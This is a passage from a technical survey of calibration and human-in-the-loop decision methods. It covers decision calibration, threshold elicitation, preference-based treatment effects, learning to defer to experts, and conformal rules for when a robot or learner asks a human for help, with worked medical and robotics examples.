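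PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods and the second-best Brier score, behind an ensemble trained on active queries. These scores come from three runs on a single walking task, but diagrams that pool all twelve tasks also show PreferenceEKF as one of the two best-calibrated methods. Across the twelve tasks, PreferenceEKF predicted preferences only slightly better with active queries than with random ones, and the difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.077$), but the ensemble clearly benefited from active queries.

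The simulated respondents also answered according to the logistic model that PreferenceEKF assumes, which makes good calibration easier to achieve. When Zhou and Biyik instead used comparisons collected from many annotators, none of the five methods predicted the answers well, and none benefited from active queries. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators had different preferences, which a single-peaked posterior cannot represent.

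## Using the estimate to set forecasts, deferral and requests for help

An error of ten percentage points in a forecast can be harmless or costly, depending on what someone does with the forecast. Take a doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a disease they may not have. If she thinks missing a case is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient, she should treat whenever the probability $p$ of disease satisfies

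$$4p > 1 - p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.2$$

Suppose a model forecasts a 60% chance of illness for patients of whom 50% are ill. The doctor treats them, as she would have with the correct figure. But if the model forecasts a 25% chance for patients of whom 15% are ill, she treats them when she shouldn't. For every 100 such patients, treating them causes 85 false alarms, while not treating them would cause 15 misses, which she considers as bad as 60 false alarms.

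### Decision calibration

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, define a kind of calibration that covers only the errors that matter to decisions. A forecast $\hat p$ is decision calibrated for a set of loss functions $\ell$ and decision rules $\delta$ if, for each of them,

$$E\big[\ell(\hat Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))\big] = E\big[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))\big]$$

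where $\hat Y$ is an outcome drawn from the forecast and $Y$ is the real outcome. The left side is the average loss the doctor expects if she believes the forecasts, and the right side is the loss she actually incurs. Two guarantees follow. She knows in advance how much loss to expect on average, and she can't do better by switching to a rule designed for someone else's losses in the set.

For a doctor with two options and a known threshold, forecasts only need to match the actual rate of disease on average among the patients she treats, and again among those she doesn't. Forecasts that are right on average over all patients can fail this test. Suppose she treats 200 of 1,000 patients. The forecasts imply that 100 of these 200 are ill, but only 80 are. Among the other 800, the forecasts imply that 40 are ill, but 60 are. Both totals are 140, so the errors cancel over the whole population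 but not within each group. She expects 100 false alarms and 40 misses, but gets 120 and 60. If a miss counts as much as four false alarms, her total loss is 360 instead of the 260 she expected.

Zhao and colleagues found this kind of gap with a model that gives probabilities for seven skin conditions. For a hypothetical hospital choosing whether to treat, the actual loss was generally much higher than the forecasts implied. Their recalibration algorithm searches for the division of forecasts among the possible actions that gives the largest discrepancies between forecasts and outcomes. It corrects the forecasts assigned to each action by their average discrepancy, then repeats the search. After recalibration, the expected and actual losses almost matched.

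A wider test on the same images used 500 random loss functions and three possible actions. About five rounds were enough to shrink the gap. The losses themselves fell only slightly, so the hospital would mainly have gained a better idea of how large they would be. On photographs from 1,000 categories, the benefit was smaller and the algorithm was more prone to overfitting.

The number of examples needed for decision calibration grows polynomially with the number of conditions and actions. Full calibration can take exponentially many examples, because every distinct list of probabilities has to be right. With only two outcomes, however, decision calibration for every possible threshold is as strict as full calibration, so we can use fewer examples only if we know something about the doctor's threshold.

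Suppose the doctor's answers place her threshold between 0.15 and 0.30, so she considers a miss between 2.3 and 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Wherever the threshold lies in that range, she leaves patients below 0.15 untreated and treats those above 0.30, so the forecasts in each of these groups only need to be right on average. Between 0.15 and 0.30, every forecast has to be right separately, because if the averages have to match for a threshold of 0.20 and also for one of 0.21, they have to match for the patients between 0.20 and 0.21. Asking the doctor more questions would narrow this range and reduce the number of forecasts that need the stricter check.

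### When to act on the forecasts as they stand

Decision-calibrated forecasts can still be wrong for many individual patients, so it isn't obvious that the doctor should follow them. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) consider a doctor who knows only how the forecasts are calibrated. She wants the policy with the highest expected utility under the worst pattern of errors the calibration allows.

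If the forecasts are decision calibrated for a doctor's problem, her best policy is to act as if they were correct. When she does, the errors cancel among the patients she treats and among those she doesn't, so her expected utility is the same whatever the pattern of errors. No other policy based on the forecasts can guarantee more, because the forecasts might be exactly right, and then acting on them is best. A doctor who knew more about the errors could still do better. For example, if she knew that patients with a 22% forecast really had a 12% risk, she would leave them untreated.

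Weaker calibration calls for more caution. If the forecasts between 10% and 30% are right only on average, and that average is 18%, the cautious doctor treats nobody in the group, not even a patient with a forecast of 29%. If only the average over all patients is right, she ignores the forecasts. In the example with 1,000 patients, 14% are ill, so she would treat nobody and miss 140 cases, for a total loss of 560. The loss would have been 360 if she had followed the faulty forecasts, so guarding against the worst case can make the loss much larger.

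Kiyani and colleagues measured this trade-off on bike-rental and house-price data, using a weak form of calibration that ordinary training produces. The cautious policy lost 2–4% of utility on ordinary test data but gained 5–7% under the errors most harmful to someone who trusted the forecasts.

### Finding the doctor's threshold

Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2023), in *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences*, find the threshold by noisy binary search, always asking about patients whose probability of disease is at the median of the current posterior. The algorithm takes the majority verdict on several similar patients as a single answer, but doesn't fix their number in advance. After $m$ patients, it stops if the numbers treated and untreated differ by at least

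$$\sqrt{2m\,\big(\ln(m+1) - \ln\gamma\big)}$$

where $\gamma$ is twice the permitted chance of a wrong verdict. With a permitted chance of 5%, this takes at least ten patients even if the doctor treats them all. If she treats 60% of such patients, it takes about 420. Questions near the threshold would be the most informative if she were perfectly consistent, but here each verdict near the threshold takes the most answers.

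The researchers tested the method on a dataset of 569 breast tumours, with simulated doctors who looked at a random selection of the 30 recorded features. After 15 answers, the average error in the threshold was 0.05–0.06, compared with 0.17–0.19 for the passive method, which learns from a fixed set of decisions. Doubling the number of answers hardly changed either figure. The researchers treated the passive method's estimate from the whole training set as the true threshold.

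An error in the threshold matters most if a program makes decisions on the doctor's behalf. If her threshold is 0.20 and the program uses 0.25, it leaves patients whose risk is between those values untreated, with an average loss equivalent to 0.125 false alarms per patient. If risks are evenly spread, a program that used 0.30 would leave twice as many of these patients untreated and double the average loss for each. The total loss therefore grows with the square of the error, so reducing the error from 0.17 to 0.06 would cut the loss to about an eighth.

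The estimate also depends on the forecasts used to choose the patients. Suppose the model gives a 30% forecast to patients whose real risk is 20%, and the doctor judges risk correctly and treats patients whose risk is at least 20%. Her answers then place the threshold at a forecast of 30%. This leads to the right decisions as long as the model stays the same. But if someone recalibrates the model and leaves the threshold at 30%, patients with a risk between 20% and 30% will go untreated.

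### Treatments with several outcomes

A threshold isn't enough when a treatment improves some outcomes and worsens others. A drug for Parkinson's disease may reduce tremor but impair thinking, and no standard scale shows how to weigh one against the other. Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, combine data on what each treatment does with a clinician's comparisons of the possible results. Their preference-based treatment effect is

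$$\Psi_x = E\big[w(Y_1 \mid Y_0, \tilde x)\big]$$

where $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are the outcomes of two similar patients, one on each treatment, and $w$ is the probability that a clinician prefers the first outcome to the second. The clinician sees only the facts $\tilde x$ that should affect this judgement, such as age. The first treatment is better for patients of type $x$ if $\Psi_x$ exceeds one half.

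Suppose a new drug always reduces tremor but leaves half the patients confused, while the old drug leaves everyone with tremor. A clinician prefers reduced tremor without confusion to tremor 90% of the time, and reduced tremor with confusion to tremor 20% of the time. The effect is the average, 0.55, which is above 0.5, so the new drug is better. If the analyst estimates the 20% as 5%, the effect becomes 0.475 and the recommendation changes. The loss is $\lvert 2\Psi_x - 1\rvert$, or 0.10, where $\Psi_x$ is the true effect. If the true effect were 0.90, the same error would not change the recommendation and there would be no loss.

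The algorithm therefore selects the comparison with the highest expected information gain about $\Psi_x$, averaged over the patients who need a treatment decision. A comparison scores zero if its answer is unrelated to the treatment effect, however uncertain that answer is. The prediction-oriented rule in the table below is closer to this than BALD is, but it is designed to predict the answer to each relevant comparison instead of their average.

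Giordani and colleagues tested the rule on a partly simulated group of 2,000 patients with 13 outcomes. The table shows the mean squared error in the treatment effect, in thousandths, averaged over 15 runs.

| Selection rule | Mild effect, 80 comparisons | Mild effect, 150 comparisons | Strong effect, 80 comparisons | Strong effect, 150 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.6 | 4.7 | 24.3 | 11.3 |
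| BALD | 8.7 | 1.7 | 18.3 | 3.4 |
| Prediction-oriented | 5.3 | 0.4 | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| Treatment effect | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

After 80 comparisons and with a mild effect, the typical error was about 5 percentage points with the new rule and 10 with random questions. The new rule's loss from wrong treatment choices was about a quarter of BALD's. By 150 comparisons, the prediction-oriented rule did almost as well as the new rule. When the two treatments led to nearly identical outcomes, all three active rules did equally well.

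The clinician was simulated, with a utility equal to a weighted sum of the symptoms. The method also treats the predicted outcomes of each treatment as exact, so the uncertainty it reports covers only the clinician's preferences. An error in the predicted rate of confusion from the drug would cause an error in $\Psi_x$, and no question to the clinician could reveal it.

### Where the expert errs

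A hospital might let a program read X-rays and defer the difficult ones to a radiologist. Deferring the images on which the program's confidence is lowest helps only if the radiologist reads them more accurately than the program does. Suppose half the images are blurred, and the program reads 95% of the sharp ones and 70% of the blurred ones correctly. Deferring the blurred images raises overall accuracy from 82.5% to 92.5% if the radiologist reads 90% of them correctly, but lowers it to 77.5% if she reads only 60% correctly.

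The hospital therefore needs to estimate where the radiologist errs, and mistakes in this estimate matter only if they change who reads an image. If the hospital estimates her accuracy on blurred images at 80% when it is 90%, she still reads them, because both figures are above the program's 70%. If it estimates 75% when her accuracy is 60%, she reads them instead of the program, and accuracy on those images is 10 percentage points lower.

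Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, add that the program should be trained with the radiologist's errors in mind. A simple program can't learn every kind of image, so its training should focus on the ones she gets wrong. They prove that for a program with VC dimension $d$, a measure of flexibility, there is some problem on which ignoring the expert during training lowers accuracy by at least $1/(d+1)$. A linear rule on ten features has a VC dimension of 11, so the loss can be at least 8 percentage points. The gain from considering the expert can be smaller for more flexible programs.

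Training the program and the deferral rule together normally requires the radiologist to read every training image. Charusaie and colleagues reduce the number of readings with an active learning scheme that assumes the correct diagnoses are already known. The algorithm keeps a version space, the set of candidate maps of where the radiologist errs that fit her readings so far, and selects images for her to read where the maps differ. It then uses one of the remaining maps to predict whether she would be right on each of a much larger set of images, and trains the program and the deferral rule on those predictions.

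In theory, reducing the permitted error from 10% to 1% roughly doubles the number of readings this scheme needs. The corresponding bound for randomly chosen readings grows about 200-fold, but the comparison is biased towards the active scheme because its proof makes stronger assumptions. The proof assumes that some combination of program and deferral rule never errs, and that some candidate map predicts every one of the radiologist's mistakes. The second assumption would fail for a radiologist who misreads half the blurred images at random.

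In a simulation with a single feature, the scheme needed fewer expert labels than two passive methods to reach a similar error. The expert was always right when the feature was below 0.3 and always wrong when it was above. This was an easy test, because there were only 100 candidate rules, and questions that each halved the candidates would find the right one in seven. Separate experiments on photographs used randomly chosen expert labels. When only a small share of the images had expert labels, training the program on all the images first, without regard to the expert, worked better than training everything together.

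### Several experts and a query budget

Asking several hospital experts about every training case soon becomes expensive. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that asks at most one expert per case. It picks an expert at random, then decides whether to query them, with a probability that depends on how much the remaining deferral rules disagree about how well that expert suits the case. As in active statistical inference, the algorithm weights each answer by one over the probability of collecting it.

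On ten standard datasets, the resulting systems were about as accurate as systems trained on every expert's answer to every case. They used 35–40% as many queries on datasets with two classes and under 30% on those with more.

Much of this saving comes from asking only one expert per case. The simulations had one expert per class, so always querying one random expert would use 50% of the full number of queries with two classes and 10% with ten. For two classes, choosing when to ask therefore accounts for the reduction from 50% to 35–40%. DeSalvo and colleagues didn't test random querying, so it isn't clear that choosing when to ask improves on it. The experts were also artificial, because each was perfect on one class and guessed on the others.

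Choosing among experts creates another calibration problem. Suppose three radiologists are all 80% accurate on a certain kind of image, and the hospital estimates each one's accuracy from 25 readings. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three will average about 87%, which is another case of the winner's curse. With ten radiologists, the highest will average about 91%. The hospital should therefore measure the chosen radiologist's accuracy on new cases before relying on the estimate.

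### A threshold for asking the expert

A program can also ask for help while it is learning. In active imitation learning, a program learns to control a machine by copying an expert, and asks what the expert would have done in some of the states it reaches. DAgger, a standard method, asks about every state. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) describes a method that asks only about unfamiliar states, measuring unfamiliarity by the distance to the fifth-nearest state that the expert has already labelled.

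The threshold comes from running the initial program without letting it ask anything and recording the distance for every state it visits. It is the distance that a chosen share $\alpha$ of these states exceed. With 999 recorded states and $\alpha = 0.93$, it is the 70th-smallest distance. If later states came from the same source as the recorded ones, the program would ask about at most 93% of them on average.

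The researchers compared the method with DAgger and two other active methods on three simulated machines. The table shows the number of queries as a percentage of DAgger's.

| Task | Conformal threshold | Best earlier active method |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| Pushing an object with a robot arm | 28.3% | 54.2% |
| Hopping on one leg | 36.7% | 27.6% |

The conformal method used about two thirds fewer queries than the best earlier method on the pendulum and about half as many on the robot arm, but a third more on the hopping task. The hopping expert often fell over, so states close to those it visited could still be part of a failure. On the robot arm, much of the saving came after the program had matched the expert. With 1,000 initial examples, the conformal method needed 260 queries to reach the expert's level and the best earlier method needed 293, but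 by the end of training the conformal method had used 708 and the earlier method 1,415.

The conformal guarantee explains little of this success. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.93 or 0.95, which would allow the program to ask about nearly every state, but on the pendulum it asked about only 3.4%. The rate fell because the program's behaviour changed and it collected more labelled states, so new states were usually close to old ones. These changes also break the guarantee, which requires new states to be exchangeable with the recorded ones. Even with a fixed program, exchangeability would fail because each state depends on the one before it.

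Firouzkouhi and colleagues kept the threshold fixed rather than recalibrating it as the program improved, because a recalibrated threshold would always mark about the same share of states as unfamiliar and so keep the query rate high. A fixed threshold lets the rate fall, but $\alpha$ then only roughly sets how often the program asks. $\alpha$ also gives no information about how often the program is wrong in states it doesn't ask about.

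### Acting, asking or learning

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot that chooses between asking a short question, which can resolve an unclear instruction, and having someone take over the controls, which is necessary when the robot lacks the skill for the task. The robot generates ten possible sequences of movements and predicts the result of each. A language model then describes these results in words and assigns probabilities to each distinct result being what the person wants and to "none of the above".

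Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a set of plausible options. If the set contains only one action, the robot takes it. If it contains several options, the robot asks the person which one they meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks for a demonstration and learns from it. For example, suppose the set includes every option with a probability of at least 20%. For the instruction "move the cup to a bin", the language model might give the left bin 55%, the right bin 40% and "none of the above" 5%, so the robot would ask which bin. If the model gave "none of the above" 90%, the robot would ask for a demonstration.

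The language model tended to be overconfident, so calibration would have made the sets of options too large to be useful. Yuan and colleagues therefore had it first list what the person might mean, then judge the options under each meaning. They calibrated on 80 examples, aiming for sets that included the right options 85% of the time. They scored each task by its worst step because one step affects the next.

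The robot needed less human control than with two earlier methods. In one, a person watches and intervenes when necessary. In the other, the robot asks for help when several copies of its program disagree. The table shows the average share of steps in which a person intervened.

| Task | Conformal sets | Person decides | Copies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
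| Inserting a block into a hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

The researchers counted a clarifying question as one step, so the comparison depends partly on how much effort a question really takes. On the two physical tasks, learning from the corrections raised the success rate on unclear instructions by a further 15 percentage points, but that is only three more successes in the 20 trials.

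Unlike the program with a fixed threshold, this robot recalibrates after it learns, because its movements no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. People therefore have to label the right options again after each round of learning. The guarantee also assumes that the descriptions of the predicted results are accurate.

A valid guarantee of 85% may not hold in the cases where the robot acts without asking. Suppose that in 40 of 100 cases the set contains several options, always including the right one. In the other 60, the set contains a single action, which is right 45 times. The overall coverage is 85%, but the robot is wrong in a quarter of the cases where it acts alone. Yuan and colleagues report coverage separately for clear instructions, unclear ones and tasks beyond the robot's ability, but these groups don't match the split between cases where the robot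 acts alone and cases where it asks. To find its error rate when it acts alone, someone has to check a random sample of those cases. If the robot acts alone a fifth of the time, getting a sample as large as the one used to check the overall rate takes five times as many randomly drawn cases.
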